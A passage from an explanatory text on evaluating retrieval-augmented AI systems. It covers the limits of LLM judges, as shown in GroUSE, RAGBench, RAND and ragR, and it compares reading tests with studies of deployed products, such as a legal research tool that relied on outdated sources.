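Judges also miss what their instructions don't cover. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) presents 144 small tests, each with a known correct grade, that cover seven ways a document-based answer can fail. Existing automatic frameworks often missed important failures, even with GPT-4 as the judge. With the researchers' own grading procedure, closed models did well, but open models did badly on some criteria despite agreeing closely with GPT-4 overall. A high correlation with a trusted judge is therefore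 not enough to approve a cheaper one. *RAGBench* (2024) found that a fine-tuned model with 400 million parameters could compete with judges many times its size, but that even the best evaluator was far from matching the true labels. Both results are two years old, and current judges are surely better.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, suggests that the task is still hard when the documents are technical. The models judged claims against the research reports they came from rather than answering questions. This is what a judge does when it scores faithfulness, except that the models sorted each claim into one of six categories instead of true or false. The categories were meant to bring out unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences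 and conflicting opinions.

Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%, well above the 17% expected from guessing evenly among six categories. Some of the mistakes may have been between neighboring categories that a yes-or-no judge would merge. RAND calls the results preliminary and the systems baseline configurations. Its researchers also tried to generate the claims automatically, but had to correct the output substantially because the systems struggled to write complex claims.

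Random mistakes by a judge mostly make the difference between two systems harder to see, but mistakes that favor one system can reverse their order. Suppose system A is right on 70 questions in 100 and system B on 65, and the judge passes every right answer. If it also passes 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, because B writes more confidently, A scores 73 and B scores 75.5. A team can check for this bias by having people regrade a sample of each system's answers, including those the judge passed.

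A judge that sees only the question, the source and the answer cannot notice that the source is out of date. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to give four scores taken from Ragas: the precision and recall of the retrieved text, faithfulness, and answer relevance. Lexis+ AI's answer about abortion law would score well on faithfulness and relevance, because it addressed the question and matched its outdated source. Catching the error takes a grader who knows the current law, or a reference answer by someone who does. Partly for this reason, Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand and refused to let such tools check themselves.

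### The case for reading tests

Developers have good reasons to keep using reading tests despite studies like these. Product studies are expensive, and companies can make them harder to run. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, and Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool before the first results came out.

The results also go out of date quickly. Lexis+ AI's responses changed while Magesh and colleagues were testing it. By October 16, 2025, five days before the news study came out, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A developer can run a reading test on a new model the day it is released.

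Outsiders can rarely tell which part of a product failed because, unlike evaluators running a reading test, they don't know exactly what text the model received. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines, Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the excerpt given to the model had left out the key information or the model had ignored it.

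A company that runs its own system can collect both kinds of evidence because it can log every retrieved passage. When graders find a wrong answer, the team can put the right document into the same prompt and ask again. If the bankruptcy question then gets the right deadline, the fault was in the search or the collection. If the answer is still wrong, the team can add the document and the user's question to its reading test.
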